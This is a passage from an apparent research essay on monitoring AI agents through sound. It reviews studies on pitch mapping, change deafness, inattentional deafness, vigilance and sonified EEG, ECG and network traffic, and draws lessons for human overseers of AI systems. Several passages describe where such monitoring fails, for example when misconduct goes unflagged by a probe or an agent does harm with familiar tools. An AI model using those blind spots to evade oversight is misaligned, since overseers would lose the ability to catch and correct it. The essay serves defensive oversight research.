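Listeners also disagree about what a rise in pitch means. *Universal Design of Auditory Graphs* includes results from an earlier experiment by Walker in which sighted students heard tones and assigned numbers to the quantities the tones seemed to represent. When the quantity was velocity, 18 of 19 students gave higher tones higher numbers. When it was size, nine did so and ten did the opposite. For dollars, the split was nine to eight, and two students showed no consistent direction. One blind participant in the later study explained that more money should sound lower because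 a single coin makes a high clink and a bag of coins makes a low thud.

Even among students who heard higher tones as more, the size of the change they heard depended on what the tone represented. Doubling the frequency multiplied their estimates of size by about 1.6 and their estimates of the number of dollars by about 2.6. An overseer might therefore take the same rise in pitch more or less seriously depending on whether the designer labeled it "risk" or "deception score".

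Listeners seem to agree more about how sound conveys danger than about how it conveys size or money, at least with harsher sounds. *Evaluating the Magnitude Estimation Approach for Designing Sonification Mapping Topologies* (Ferguson and Brewster, 2019) describes an earlier study in which 13 of 15 people heard more noise as more danger, and 12 of 13 heard more roughness (a rapid flutter in loudness) the same way.

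Ferguson and Brewster then tested whether it matters if a designer gets the direction of a mapping wrong. They explained the mapping to 24 people and asked them to rank three WiFi networks by how secure they sounded. Half the time the mapping ran against expectations, with the cleanest tone for the least secure network. People made only ten errors in 288 rankings, and reversing the direction had no significant effect on speed or reported effort. So explaining a mapping can largely make up for a wrong direction. But the task was easy, with three levels and unlimited replays. Ferguson and Brewster used three levels because people in another of their studies had found ten hard to interpret.

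An explanation may not be enough for everyone. In *Pitch change, sonification, and musical expertise*, Neuhoff, Knight and Wayand compared listeners with different amounts of musical training and found that some with little or none confused rising and falling pitch, even when the change was easy to hear. An employer could give overseers a five-minute hearing test to catch this. In a 2019 paper, Neuhoff adds that sonification designers are often musicians, who hear such things more easily than most people, and recommends judging a design by how well it works for the weakest listeners in the target group.

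### Several sounds at once

Sounds from several sources reach each ear as one mixed vibration. The brain sorts it into *auditory streams*, sequences of sound that each seem to come from a single source. Sounds are more likely to join the same stream if they are close in pitch, similar in timbre or from the same direction. When a high note and a low note alternate slowly, people hear one melody jumping between them, but when the notes alternate quickly enough, people hear a high stream and a separate low one.

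Once the sounds have split, people become poor at judging the order of notes in different streams. This is a problem for a display that plays event sounds over a probe's tone. The designer wants the two to form separate streams so that the overseer can follow either one, but the overseer may then be unsure whether the tone rose just before or just after a burst of edits. The overseer should check the order in the log before drawing any conclusion about cause.

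*Masking* happens when one sound makes another harder or impossible to hear. It is strongest when the sounds are close in frequency, because they then excite the same part of the inner ear. *Neural dynamics of change detection in crowded acoustic scenes* kept masking low by spacing tones at least two "equivalent rectangular bandwidths" apart, each roughly the width of the ear's filter at that frequency. By the standard formula, only five tones fit at this spacing within the range of the probe's tone, 220 to 880 Hz. They would also have to stay at fixed pitches. If several scores each controlled the pitch of a tone, the tones would cross and mask one another, and the listener might not know afterward which was which.

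Even when sounds don't mask each other, people have trouble counting more than a few at once. In a 1989 experiment by the musicologist David Huron, expert musicians could usually tell how many voices of similar timbre were playing when there were up to three, but made many more mistakes with four or more.

Following one stream among many is easier, provided the listener knows which one to follow. In *Detection of Appearing and Disappearing Objects in Complex Acoustic Scenes*, Cervantes Constantino, Pinggera and colleagues (2012) played ten people two-second scenes made of 4, 8 or 14 pulsing tones, each with its own pitch and rhythm. The listeners also heard one pulsing tone alone and had to say whether it was in the scene. When they heard that tone before the scene, they did better than guessing even with 14 tones. When they heard it afterwards, they did better than guessing with 4 or 8 tones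 but not with 14. So an overseer who already suspects one agent could probably pick out its sound among many. An overseer who learns of a problem later should replay the recording rather than rely on memory.

People can also take in several properties of one sound, though only crudely. Adding loudness to pitch raised the capacity of Pollack's listeners from 2.5 bits to 3.1, well below the 4.8 expected if the two capacities added up. In a larger test, Pollack and Ficks varied six properties, including pitch, loudness, rhythm and location, and gave each five possible values. Listeners rated all six and conveyed 7.2 bits in total, enough to separate about 150 kinds of sound. That is only 1.2 bits per property, slightly more than a choice between low and high. A display built this way could show an overseer which of six measurements were high, but not how high each one was.

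These were laboratory sounds, and people who work with meaningful ones may do better. According to Brosowsky's review of patient monitoring, anaesthetists and people without their training could both detect changes in several measurements about as well by ear as by eye.

### Changes that go unheard

Much of monitoring is noticing that something has changed. People often miss changes that are obvious to anyone who knows about them, a failure called *change deafness*.

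How much a listener notices depends heavily on whether a sound starts or stops. In their main experiment, Cervantes Constantino and colleagues asked seven people to press a button if a tone joined or left a scene of up to 14 tones. They almost always noticed a new tone, however crowded the scene was, but they missed more disappearances as the scenes became more crowded. When they did notice a disappearance, they could rarely identify which tone had gone. New tones were still easier to notice when every scene also contained a large, irrelevant jump in loudness, so the listeners weren't just reacting to the slight change in volume as a tone came or went.

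*Change deafness for real spatialized environmental scenes* explains why it might be easier to notice a new sound than to notice that one has stopped. A new sound has an onset, which tends to attract attention automatically. To notice that a sound has stopped, the listener has to compare what is still playing with a memory of what was playing before.

A display should therefore signal trouble by adding a sound, never by removing one. The faint tick suggested earlier as a sign that data are still arriving breaks this rule, because an overseer could easily fail to notice that it had stopped. It would be safer for a separate program to watch for missing data and play a new sound. A new sound should also play when an agent stops writing to its log, because a sonification of the log would otherwise go silent.

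Listeners can also miss new sounds. When Cervantes Constantino and colleagues played a distracting sound just as another sound appeared or disappeared, people missed more of both kinds of change, even though the distractor didn't mask any of the tones. In an agent display, a burst of harmless file clicks could similarly distract the overseer just as something important begins.

Training helps a lot. Ball, Wisniewski and colleagues (2022), in *The impacts of training on change deafness and build-up*, played 20 people four everyday sounds at once, such as a dog, a harp and a telephone, each from a different direction. On half the trials, two of the sounds swapped places, and the scene alternated between the two arrangements until the listener decided whether anything was changing. Ten people had practised the listening task with feedback for about an hour the day before, while the other ten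 had practised a visual task.

The trained group had a sensitivity score, d′, of 3.61, compared with 1.95 for the others. A listener with no bias towards either answer would be right about 96% of the time with the first score and 84% with the second. The trained group improved early in training, and the improvement carried over fully to sounds they had never practised with. They also became less inclined to answer "same", which is useful in an overseer. But half the trials contained a change. If only one in 500 did, as in the earlier example, even a listener who was right 96% of the time would be wrong in about 19 of every 20 reports of a change.

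### Is the ear always open?

A common argument for auditory displays is that people can't close their ears. Brosowsky adds that people share their time between two tasks more efficiently when one is visual and the other auditory. But people can still miss a clearly audible sound because their attention is elsewhere, which is called *inattentional deafness*.

*Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* reports an experiment in which 28 pilots made two landings in a flight simulator. All 28 noticed an alarm that sounded during a landing when nothing else was wrong. When it sounded while they were dealing with windshear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind, 11 of them (39%) didn't report it or react appropriately. Having already heard the alarm seemed to help, since eight of those 11 flew the windshear landing first.

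The number of different sounds affects how much listeners miss, as does their workload. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 people did a simulated aviation task while listening for a target tone. With no other work to do, they missed 0.5% of the targets when it was the only tone and 1.1% when there were two different tones. With three tones they missed 24%, and with three tones and a heavy workload they missed 69%. This suggests that busy listeners might miss many of the sounds in the display sketched earlier, which had five event sounds and a continuous tone. Distinct timbres might be easier to tell apart than different tones, but that would need testing with busy listeners.

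Pilots can also miss sounds during real flights. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* (Callan, Gateau and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 13 pilots flew an aeroplane for about an hour while their brain activity was recorded. They had to press a button whenever they heard one of two chirps, which were easy to hear over the engine. Meanwhile an instructor gave them difficult tasks, such as finding a grass airstrip or preparing to land with a simulated engine failure. The pilots tended to miss chirps during heavier manoeuvring. When they missed one, their brain waves were less closely synchronised with the sound from about 0.12 to 0.23 seconds after it began, which is early enough to suggest that they had not simply heard the chirp and decided to ignore it.

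Workload doesn't always affect whether people notice a sound, however. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, but only 7 did during a hard one. A later series of four experiments, which used listening tasks, found no such effect. Demanding visual work may therefore interfere with hearing more than demanding listening does. That would be a problem for an overseer, whose other work is mostly reading.

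*P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (Giraudet, St-Louis et al., 2015) points to growing evidence that vision and hearing share a limited supply of attention. A visual task may still be easier to combine with an auditory task than with another visual one, but listening takes some attention, and a person who is busy enough may have none left for it.

The ear is open to sound from every direction, but that doesn't mean people will notice what they hear. An overseer reading code probably has more attention to spare than a pilot in windshear. But the overseer will be busiest during an incident, perhaps while investigating one agent as a second begins to misbehave. They would then be most likely to miss a background sound, just when it would be most valuable.

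To make missed warnings less likely, designers could let overseers hear each serious warning in practice before they need it, as the result with the calm landing suggests. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested alarms with a rough sound under heavy workload and found that they helped. An important warning could also repeat until the overseer acknowledges it, so that an overseer who misses it the first time can still hear it.

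### Hours of listening

People who watch or listen for rare events get worse at it as time passes, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, when Britain's air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved one step round a blank dial every second and report when it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times every half hour. Their detection rate had clearly fallen after 30 minutes, and it fell more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

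People who listen for signals also get worse at detecting them over time. In later research, people have generally detected more signals by ear than by eye, and their performance has often declined less, though not in every experiment. Part of the advantage is that listeners can look away without missing a signal, which would also help someone overseeing an AI system. The rest may depend on the task, because it is hard to make visual and auditory signals equally difficult to detect.

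Misconduct by an AI system may also be much rarer than Mackworth's double jumps, which came every two and a half minutes. The week of runs in the earlier example contained 20 cases of misconduct, so an overseer who spent five eight-hour days listening to it would encounter one case every two hours. People tend to miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, so an overseer would probably do worse than the listeners in the studies of change deafness and inattentional deafness, where targets were also much more frequent. Half of Ball and colleagues' trials contained a change, and one in five of the chirps played to the pilots was a target.

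Over a long session, people also show *habituation*, responding less and less to a sound that keeps repeating without consequences. This is partly what a designer wants, since ordinary activity should fade into the background so that anything new stands out. But people also habituate to warnings that are usually false. If a deception score spiked by chance every 20 seconds, an overseer would soon learn to ignore the spikes. If the sound drifts slowly, getting a little harsher every hour, the overseer may also get used to each new level.

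The other problem is annoyance, which can end the monitoring altogether. Ferguson and Brewster cite cases of nuclear control room operators, train drivers and pilots turning off auditory displays because they sounded unpleasant or gave misleading information. An overseer working from home could do the same with one click, without the company noticing. Rough sounds seem to convey danger well and may get through to busy people, but they are likely to be among the first that people tire of. It makes sense to save them for rare warnings and use softer sounds for continuous monitoring.

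There is much less evidence about whole working days. The pilots listened for about an hour. Sessions in the pulsing-tone experiments lasted up to two hours, but people worked in runs of about ten minutes and could rest in between. These results can't show how an overseer would perform seven hours into a shift or three months into the job.

### A realistic load

An overseer who is also doing other work could reasonably start with one continuous sound and two kinds of warning. They could probably recognise about three levels of the continuous sound without a reference, and notice much smaller changes while paying attention to it. In direct monitoring, where listening is the main task, they might recognise five or six levels. A second continuous sound, well separated in pitch and timbre, could signal two levels, normal and high. Routine events could play as a quiet background texture, as long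 as the overseer doesn't have to react to particular ones.

Additional sounds would compete for the listener's attention. In *Busy and confused?*, misses jumped when the number of tones rose from two to three. That is a good reason to strictly limit the number of warnings, although the limit might differ for other sounds. If a company wants to monitor ten signals, its software should combine them or choose which one to play.

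For direct monitoring, shifts of 20 to 30 minutes seem sensible, because the vigilance decrement appears within about that time. Peripheral monitoring could go on for longer, but the company should test whether it is working. It could insert recorded examples of misconduct at random times and count how many the overseer catches, which would measure sensitivity under real working conditions. If the catch rate falls during the afternoon, the shift is too long for that person and that display. The tests would also make targets less rare, which might help the overseer keep listening.

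## What has listening to medical signals shown?

Much of the measured evidence on sonification comes from medicine, and some of it concerns a problem similar to reading activations. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It has many channels, and people without special training can make little sense of it on a screen. Several research groups have tested whether such people understand it better by ear.

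### The pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter beeps once per heartbeat, and the pitch of the beep falls as blood oxygen saturation falls.

In *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* (2019), Riveros Perez, Jimenez and colleagues tested how well 60 anaesthesia staff could judge heart rate and oxygen saturation from recordings played in a quiet room. They counted a saturation estimate as accurate if it was within two percentage points. When saturation stayed at 100%, the average error was between 1.6 and 3.1 points, which a listener could achieve by assuming that the patient was fine. When saturation started at 97% and fell by two points every three seconds while the heart slowed down, the average error was about 3.7 points. Staff were worst at judging a rising heart rate, with an average error of about 22 beats per minute. Seeing the waveforms without any numbers didn't significantly help.

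Earlier research had found that clinicians can hear whether oxygen saturation is rising or falling, but not how far it has moved or what its current level is. This fits the finding that people are much better at comparing tones than at identifying them. The tones also differ between manufacturers. Riveros Perez and colleagues cite measurements of 21 oximeters in which the pitch for 100% saturation ranged from 479 to 921 Hz, almost an octave, so a pitch that means "normal" on one machine could mean "falling" on another. Auditory displays for AI systems could easily have the same problem if each maker chose its own pitch for a safe score.

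Deaths related to anaesthesia fell as pulse oximeters spread through richer countries. But oximeters give oxygen saturation as a number as well as a tone, and anaesthesia improved in other ways over the same period, so it's unclear how much the tone contributed.

### Hearing a seizure

Seizures without convulsions are common in intensive care and can damage the brain if untreated. To detect one, a technician normally has to attach electrodes and a specialist has to read the recording, and the process can take hours. The neurologist Josef Parvizi and the computer-music specialist Chris Chafe wanted nurses and junior doctors to be able to check for these seizures themselves.

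Most EEG activity is too slow to hear directly, so Parvizi and Chafe used one channel to control the pitch, loudness and vowel-like quality of a synthetic singing voice. Normal brain activity produces a fairly steady tone, while a seizure makes the voice wobble loudly and rhythmically, like vibrato. The sound keeps the timing of the original signal rather than speeding it up, so it can play live.

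*Detecting silent seizures by their sound* (Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could hear seizures in 84 EEG clips, each 15 seconds long. Three senior specialists classified the clips by majority vote, with seven as seizures, 25 as seizure-like patterns, and 52 as normal or slow. After a four-minute training video, 34 medical students and 30 nurses listened to one channel from each side of the head. The researchers counted an answer as "seizure" if the listener heard one on either side. Twelve neurologists and 29 students looked at the same clips on a page with 18 channels.

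In the headline results, students detected 98% of the seizures by ear and nurses 95%, while neurologists detected 88% by eye and students 76%. (The body of the paper reports 86% for the neurologists on seizures alone.) But listeners also raised many false alarms, so the full results are less one-sided.

| Group | Sensitivity, seizures only | Specificity, seizures only | Sensitivity, seizure-like included | Specificity, seizure-like included |
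|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Students by ear | 98% | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| Nurses by ear | 95% | 65% | 77% | 82% |
| Neurologists by eye | 86% | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Students by eye | 76% | 65% | 62% | 65% |

The sensitivity in the paper's abstract comes from the first column and the specificity from the last, so the listeners did not achieve both at once. The rates imply that a typical student heard a seizure in all seven seizure clips, about 18 of the 25 seizure-like clips, and about eight of the other 52. The students had learned to detect strong rhythm, which seizure and seizure-like clips both have. Parvizi and colleagues accept this and recommend the method for triage, meaning a quick first check to decide who needs a specialist.

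The high sensitivity is also based on only seven seizures. All 34 students heard the same seven, and between them they missed a seizure only about five times, but adding more listeners would not show how well people detect other seizures. The comparison with the screen wasn't quite even either, because listeners chose between "seizure", "nonseizure" and "I do not know", while viewers had to pick out specific findings from a longer list. Parvizi and Chafe had a commercial interest in the result, since they invented the method and co-founded Ceribell, a company that licensed it from Stanford.

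Still, students did clearly better by ear than by eye, and 27 of them took both tests. For people who can't read EEG, a few minutes of training and a well-chosen sound seem to help a lot.

### Other sounds, other mistakes

A different way of sonifying EEG gave much weaker results. Loui, Koplin-Green and colleagues (2014), in *Rapidly Learned Identification of Epileptic Seizures from Sonified EEG*, turned ten-second recordings from children and young people with epilepsy into music. They kept every 20th data point, scaled the values to a range of about three octaves, and rounded each one to the nearest note of a pentatonic scale, which has five notes per octave. A synthesizer then played 12.8 notes a second, with random changes in loudness.

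Forty-three psychology students tried to identify seizures by listening to 26 clips, half of which contained one. They got 53.1% right, which was not significantly better than guessing. After hearing six labelled examples, which took about a minute, they judged 26 new clips and got 63.4% right. They detected 63.5% of the seizures, up from 50%, and mistook 38% of the normal clips for seizures, down from 44%. One of the three seizure examples used for training may not have contained a full seizure, which may have made the training less effective.

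It's impossible to say exactly why these listeners did so much worse than Parvizi's, because the recordings, training and sounds were all different. But the mapping probably lost useful information. At 12.8 samples a second, it couldn't reproduce any rhythm faster than 6.4 Hz, and rounding to the scale removed small changes in the signal. Loudness varied at random, so listeners had to ignore it, whereas Parvizi and Chafe had used it to convey the strength of a seizure. Loui and colleagues chose musical notes partly because they expected pleasant sounds to be easier to follow.

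A survey about newborn babies produced the opposite kind of mistake. *Clinical implementation of a neonatal seizure detection algorithm* (Temko, Marnane and colleagues, 2015) compared several ways to present the output of an automatic seizure detector. Each added something to the simplified EEG trace that staff already used: a yes-or-no line, a curve of the seizure probability, a colour map, or sound. For the sound, the researchers raised the EEG's frequencies a thousandfold but played it only ten times faster, so an hour of EEG lasted about six minutes. The detector selected one channel from each side of the head and raised the volume when the probability of a seizure was high.

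People marked when they thought each seizure began and ended. The group given the sound had the highest specificity but the second-lowest sensitivity. Some seizures produced a high-pitched noise that nothing else produced, so listeners were usually right when they heard it. They tended to miss seizures that didn't produce it.

There were only nine test recordings, and the visual results came from five specialists in newborn care, while the listeners included people from outside healthcare. This is therefore weak evidence about how sound compares with screens, but it illustrates a risk for AI oversight. If one kind of deception made an unmistakable noise, an overseer might listen for that noise and overlook other kinds. For their clinical trial, Temko and colleagues chose a visual display that combined the yes-or-no output with the probability curve.

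### At the bedside

*Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* (Fratangelo, Lolli and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which doctors used Ceribell's device on real patients who might be having a seizure.

In one study, doctors without epilepsy training assessed 34 intensive-care patients, then listened to 30 seconds of EEG from each side of the head and assessed them again. Sensitivity rose from 0% to 100%, and specificity from 76% to 85%. Only one patient was having a nonconvulsive seizure while the doctors listened, so the change in sensitivity is based on a single case, while the change in specificity is based on many more. A conference abstract about this research, by Hobbs, Mlynash and Gururangan (2017) in *The Brain Stethoscope*, reports that inappropriate decisions to treat fell from 28% to 6%. Ceribell funded the work.

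A study in two emergency departments had a similar problem. Emergency doctors at one hospital used the sound to assess 14 patients. They suspected a seizure in two and were right about one, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92%. *From prehospital care to the emergency department*, a 2026 review, warns that the study recorded very few seizures and therefore had wide margins of error.

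The largest study covered 181 patients at five American hospitals. Doctors listened to a patient's signals for a minute and then looked at the waveforms for another minute. Their sensitivity rose from 77.8% before the test to 100% afterwards, and their specificity rose from 63.9% to 89%. Only nine patients were having seizures at the time, so the rise in sensitivity reflects two more patients correctly suspected. Because the doctors had also seen the waveforms, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from listening.

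The same study showed a limit of listening only on request. Seventeen patients had a seizure during the recording, but eight of them had one only after the doctor had finished the check. Somebody would have had to keep listening to catch those by ear.

Ceribell began with sonification, but "the current device relies on AI rather than sound", according to Wollman's *An AI-Powered Stethoscope for the Brain*, a Stanford article about Parvizi's work. In April 2025 the American regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared a version of Ceribell's seizure detection software for sale.

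The software measures how much of the recent recording consists of seizure activity and raises an alert when the share passes a threshold. Fratangelo and colleagues report that a recent version detected prolonged seizures with 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity in 665 recordings from 11 hospitals. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the listening tests, because prolonged seizures are easier to detect than brief ones. The software can fail badly with unfamiliar patients. An earlier version missed every seizure in a group of 21 people in a coma after cardiac arrest, four of whom had seizures.

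None of these sources directly compares the software with a listener, so Ceribell's change of direction doesn't prove that listening was less accurate. But software can monitor a patient all night without a nurse beside the bed. Probes can likewise monitor an AI system continuously without a person listening. If a probe can recognise a pattern reliably, a company has little reason to pay somebody to listen for it.

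### Letting an AI control the playback speed

Listening may be more useful when software narrows down what people hear. Gomez-Quintana, O’Shea and colleagues (2022), in *A method for AI assisted human interpretation of neonatal EEG*, used an AI to decide how fast a recording should play. Their system has five main steps:

1. It removes noise from eight EEG channels, including interference from the heartbeat, and makes sections that don't look like seizures quieter.
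2. A neural network estimates the probability of a seizure for every second of the recording.
3. A phase vocoder, a tool that can change the pitch and speed of a signal separately, moves the EEG into the audible range.
4. The seizure probability controls the speed. Likely seizures play at about 60 times normal speed, and everything else plays much faster.
5. The system mixes the channels into stereo, with small delays between the ears to suggest where each electrode is.

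On average, an hour of EEG becomes about five seconds of sound, which is 720 times normal speed. Suppose that three minutes of the hour (5% of the recording) look like a seizure. At 60 times normal speed, they take up three of the five seconds (60% of the sound), so the other 57 minutes have to fit into two seconds, at about 1,700 times normal speed.

Twenty-three clinicians listened to recordings from 79 newborns and judged whether each contained a seizure. Their only training was five examples, apparently from the same 79 recordings. The researchers compared the clinicians' majority vote on each recording with that of three EEG experts. The clinicians' vote correctly identified 42 of the 47 babies with seizures (a sensitivity of 0.89) and 25 of the 32 without (a specificity of 0.78).

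Gomez-Quintana and colleagues claim that people and AI together beat the AI alone. To compare them, they reduced the AI's output for each baby to its highest smoothed probability, then plotted the AI's sensitivity and specificity at every threshold. The clinicians' result lies above this curve, so at the same specificity, the AI alone would have caught fewer babies with seizures.

This is encouraging, but it is one point from 79 recordings, and the paper's main text has no significance test for the difference. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence intervals are about 77% to 95% for sensitivity and 61% to 89% for specificity. The result also comes from a majority vote of 23 clinicians, which is usually more accurate than one person's judgment, and someone monitoring an AI system would normally listen alone.

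It's also unclear what the listening added. The clinicians could hear how long a suspicious episode lasted and how it developed, whereas the AI's score kept only the peak. The study didn't test whether a better summary of the AI's output, or clinicians viewing the same sections on a screen, might have done as well.

The clinicians' mistakes show how much they depended on the AI. Among babies with seizures, the AI's average probability was 0.79 for the babies the clinicians detected and 0.23 for the five they missed. A low AI score predicted a miss almost perfectly (AUROC 0.981). This is expected, because the system plays a seizure faster and more quietly when the AI doesn't recognise it. Listening may have helped the clinicians interpret what the AI flagged, but it gave them little chance of catching seizures the AI missed.

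An agent's log could play in the same way, with a probe's score controlling the speed. A person could review an hour-long run in seconds and hear the suspicious parts in some detail. But if the probe missed ten seconds of misconduct, they might play at 1,700 times normal speed and last six milliseconds. Slowing down a few randomly chosen sections as well would give the listener some chance of hearing misconduct the probe missed, but would make the recording longer.

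Listening saves time, though somewhat less than the researchers suggest. They compare five seconds of listening with the two minutes or so an expert takes to read an hour of EEG. But the experts marked individual seizures, while the listeners only had to decide whether there was one. Anyone who needed to know when a seizure happened would still have to open the recording, just as an overseer would have to open an agent's log.

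### Hearing a heart attack

The evidence closest to live monitoring comes from a trial with electrocardiograms, or ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. In one type of heart attack, a part of the trace called the ST segment rises above its normal level. The change can come and go, so a single ECG may miss it.

Hermann, Grautoff and colleagues (2025), in *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG*, designed sounds for this change. A standard ECG has 12 leads, each of which shows the heart from a different angle. In the design the researchers chose, each lead gets a short tone whose pitch depends on how far the ST segment is from normal.

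| ST segment | Pitch compared with heartbeat tone (semitones) | Length (milliseconds) | Extra loudness (decibels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strongly lowered | −8 | 100 | 15 |
| Moderately lowered | −5 | 80 | 5 |
| Normal | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Moderately raised | +4 | 80 | 5 |
| Strongly raised | +7 | 100 | 15 |

Six tones follow every eighth heartbeat, and the other six come two beats later. At 80 beats a minute, the listener gets a full update every six seconds. A healthy heart produces short, quiet notes at a constant pitch, while an abnormal lead makes its note longer, louder, brighter and different in pitch. All these properties represent the same measurement, so they reinforce each other.

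In a first test, 44 medical students made 660 judgements by ear and never confused a healthy ECG with a heart attack. They were 82% accurate when they also had to identify the heart attack's location and severity. But the ECGs came from a training mannequin's simulator, with a constant heart rate and clean signals, so real patients' ECGs would be harder to judge.

Tiesmeier, Tielking and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial with 32 of these students, reported in *Electrocardiogram sonification accelerates detection of ST elevation myocardial infarction*. The students worked in pairs as an ambulance crew, treating a mannequin with chest pain. Its first ECG was normal, but ninety seconds later it changed to show a heart attack. Every team had the usual screen, and half also had the sound. The equipment failed for one team with sound, which left seven teams with sound and eight without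 in the analysis.

After the first ECG, the teams with sound reached the correct diagnosis 163 seconds sooner (95% confidence interval 74 to 252 seconds). This estimate accounts for the fact that they happened to take part later in the study.

| Stage | With sound | Screen only |
|---|---:|---:|
| First ECG to second ECG | 118 seconds | 262 seconds |
| Second ECG to diagnosis | 10 seconds | 36 seconds |
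| First ECG to diagnosis | 133 seconds | 302 seconds |

Most of the gain came from taking the second ECG earlier. The sound seems to have prompted the students to check again, and even the teams without it recognised the heart attack fairly quickly once they had taken the second ECG. Peripheral monitoring is supposed to prompt such checks. An overseer who hears a change in an agent's behaviour could likewise open the log sooner, without having to work out from the sound alone what the agent is doing.

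But the trial compared a screen plus sound with a screen alone. The software behind the sound had already measured the ST segments and sorted them into five levels, so it could also have triggered an ordinary alarm or a flashing warning, either of which might have saved as much time. The students had also practised with the sounds beforehand, and no scenario lasted longer than 13 minutes.

Student teams that found the sound less pleasant got from the second ECG to the diagnosis faster, by about 16 seconds for each point lower they rated its pleasantness. Teams that found it less helpful were slower. Tiesmeier and colleagues speculate that people who liked the sound felt more in control and were more willing to wait and see.

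This analysis used only seven teams and included four questionnaire answers at once, which leaves very little data to separate the effects of those answers. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis for later studies. Making a display unpleasant on this basis would be a mistake, especially for overseers who would have to hear it for hours instead of minutes.

### Brain waves and activations

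People can quickly learn to recognise a distinctive pattern by ear in data they can't read on a screen. The students in Parvizi's study needed only a four-minute video to do so. Of the medical results, this is the most likely to carry over to AI. If some kind of misconduct made a probe's score rise and fall in a regular rhythm, an overseer could probably learn to recognise that rhythm about as quickly.

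However, the listeners in these studies knew what they were listening for. The EEG listeners only had to decide whether they heard a seizure, and the ambulance crews had practised with the sounds of a heart attack. The doctors at the bedside were listening because they already suspected a seizure. Somebody monitoring an AI system may have no particular reason to suspect misconduct, and no example of the kind that occurs.

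Doctors have recorded EEGs for about a century and know that certain rhythms indicate a seizure, though the three experts who assessed the 79 newborns did not all agree about 18 of them. Researchers have no comparable tradition of interpreting activations. They can label a run as deceptive because of what the model did, but nobody knows whether deception has a characteristic rhythm in the activations, or whether it would be the same in the next model.

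Overseers could still learn from labelled runs, as the students learned from labelled clips. But researchers also train probes on labelled runs, and a probe can process every token without fatigue. Nurses who recognise seizures by ear are valuable because the specialist is often hours away. An overseer who had learned to detect only what a probe already detects would add much less than those nurses do. To justify the effort, the overseer would have to notice something the labels left out, and none of these medical studies tested whether listeners can do that.

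Agent events are closer to the medical cases because a company can decide in advance which events are serious, as cardiologists have decided that a raised ST segment is serious.

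## What has listening to computer networks and industrial processes shown?

Network traffic is more like an AI agent's log than a heartbeat is. It consists of separate events, nearly all of them harmless, and someone may be trying to hide a harmful one among the rest. Computers send data in packets, each carrying a source address, a destination address and a port number that determines which program will handle it on arrival. Large organisations watch this traffic from security operations centres, where analysts read dashboards and work through alerts, many of them false. Researchers have been trying for more than two decades to let these analysts monitor traffic by ear as well.

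### Hearing four kinds of attack

*Hearing Attacks in Network Data* (Axon, Happa and colleagues, 2019) reports the most informative listening test. The system samples network packets and plays each sampled packet as a short chord.

| Traffic | Sound |
|---|---|
| Packets per second | Tempo |
| Packet size | Length of the note, up to one second |
| Incoming or outgoing | Left or right speaker |
| Protocol (the type of transfer) | Instrument, such as piano for file transfers |
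| Source address, destination address, destination port | Low, middle and high notes |
| Common or unusual address or port | Note that fits the harmony or clashes with it |

To decide what is unusual, the system lists the most common addresses and ports in the first part of the recording. It gives anything not on the list a dissonant note and is more likely to include it in the sample.

The researchers simulated a network of 25 computers that exchanged about 4,500 packets a second with 40 outside machines, and added four problems. In a denial-of-service attack, ten machines flooded the network with requests, which produced low, dissonant clarinet notes. In a port scan, two machines tried one port after another, looking for a way in, and the dissonance was high. In a data theft, files were sent to an unfamiliar address, which produced piano notes on the right. In a loss of connectivity, services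 stopped one after another and the music thinned out, sometimes to silence.

Thirty computer science and security researchers heard half a minute of normal traffic, then a recording that contained all four attacks. They had to click a mouse whenever they heard something abnormal, but hadn't been told what an attack would sound like. They then learned how the system worked, practised on three more recordings, and took the test again with a new recording.

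| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks detected | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Average time to detect denial of service | 2.5 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Average time to detect port scan | 2.2 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Average time to detect data theft | 2.7 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Average time to detect loss of connectivity | 6.2 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

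Training mainly reduced false alarms and didn't make people faster. Nine of the ten attacks that listeners missed before training were losses of connectivity. Some listeners thought the resulting silence meant the recording had finished. People are also worse at noticing that a sound has stopped than that one has started.

After training, listeners also named the type of attack correctly in 114 of 120 cases. In all six mistakes, they mistook a port scan for denial of service. Both attacks came from unfamiliar addresses and so produced low dissonant notes, and listeners had to notice the extra dissonance at higher pitches to tell them apart. When two attacks happened at once, 24 of the 30 listeners realised there was more than one, and 16 identified both. Five of the six who didn't realise had heard a port scan and denial of service together.

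The results before training are the most encouraging for AI oversight, because an overseer may have to notice misconduct that nobody has assigned a sound to. But the attacks were audible only because the software used the list of common addresses to make them stand out. The denial-of-service attack added about 20 packets a second to 4,500, and the data theft added three. Nobody could have heard these changes if every packet had sounded alike. A program that counted packets from unlisted addresses might have caught the same attacks.

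A designer could copy the method by listing the commands, files and websites that an agent normally uses, and playing a dissonant note for anything else. The designer wouldn't have to define misconduct, but an agent that used a familiar tool on a familiar file to do something harmful would still sound harmonious.

Rare but harmless events would also sound suspicious. In the simulated network, small file transfers occasionally happened for ordinary reasons, and their piano notes stood out from the other instruments. Many of the false clicks before training coincided with these transfers.

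Axon and colleagues conclude that musical experience made no significant difference, but they report a significance test only for response time. After training, the 20 people with musical experience had a precision of 0.90, and the 10 without had 0.76. The groups are too small to establish whether musical experience affects precision, but an employer shouldn't assume that everyone would raise equally few false alarms.

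### From a few minutes to a working day

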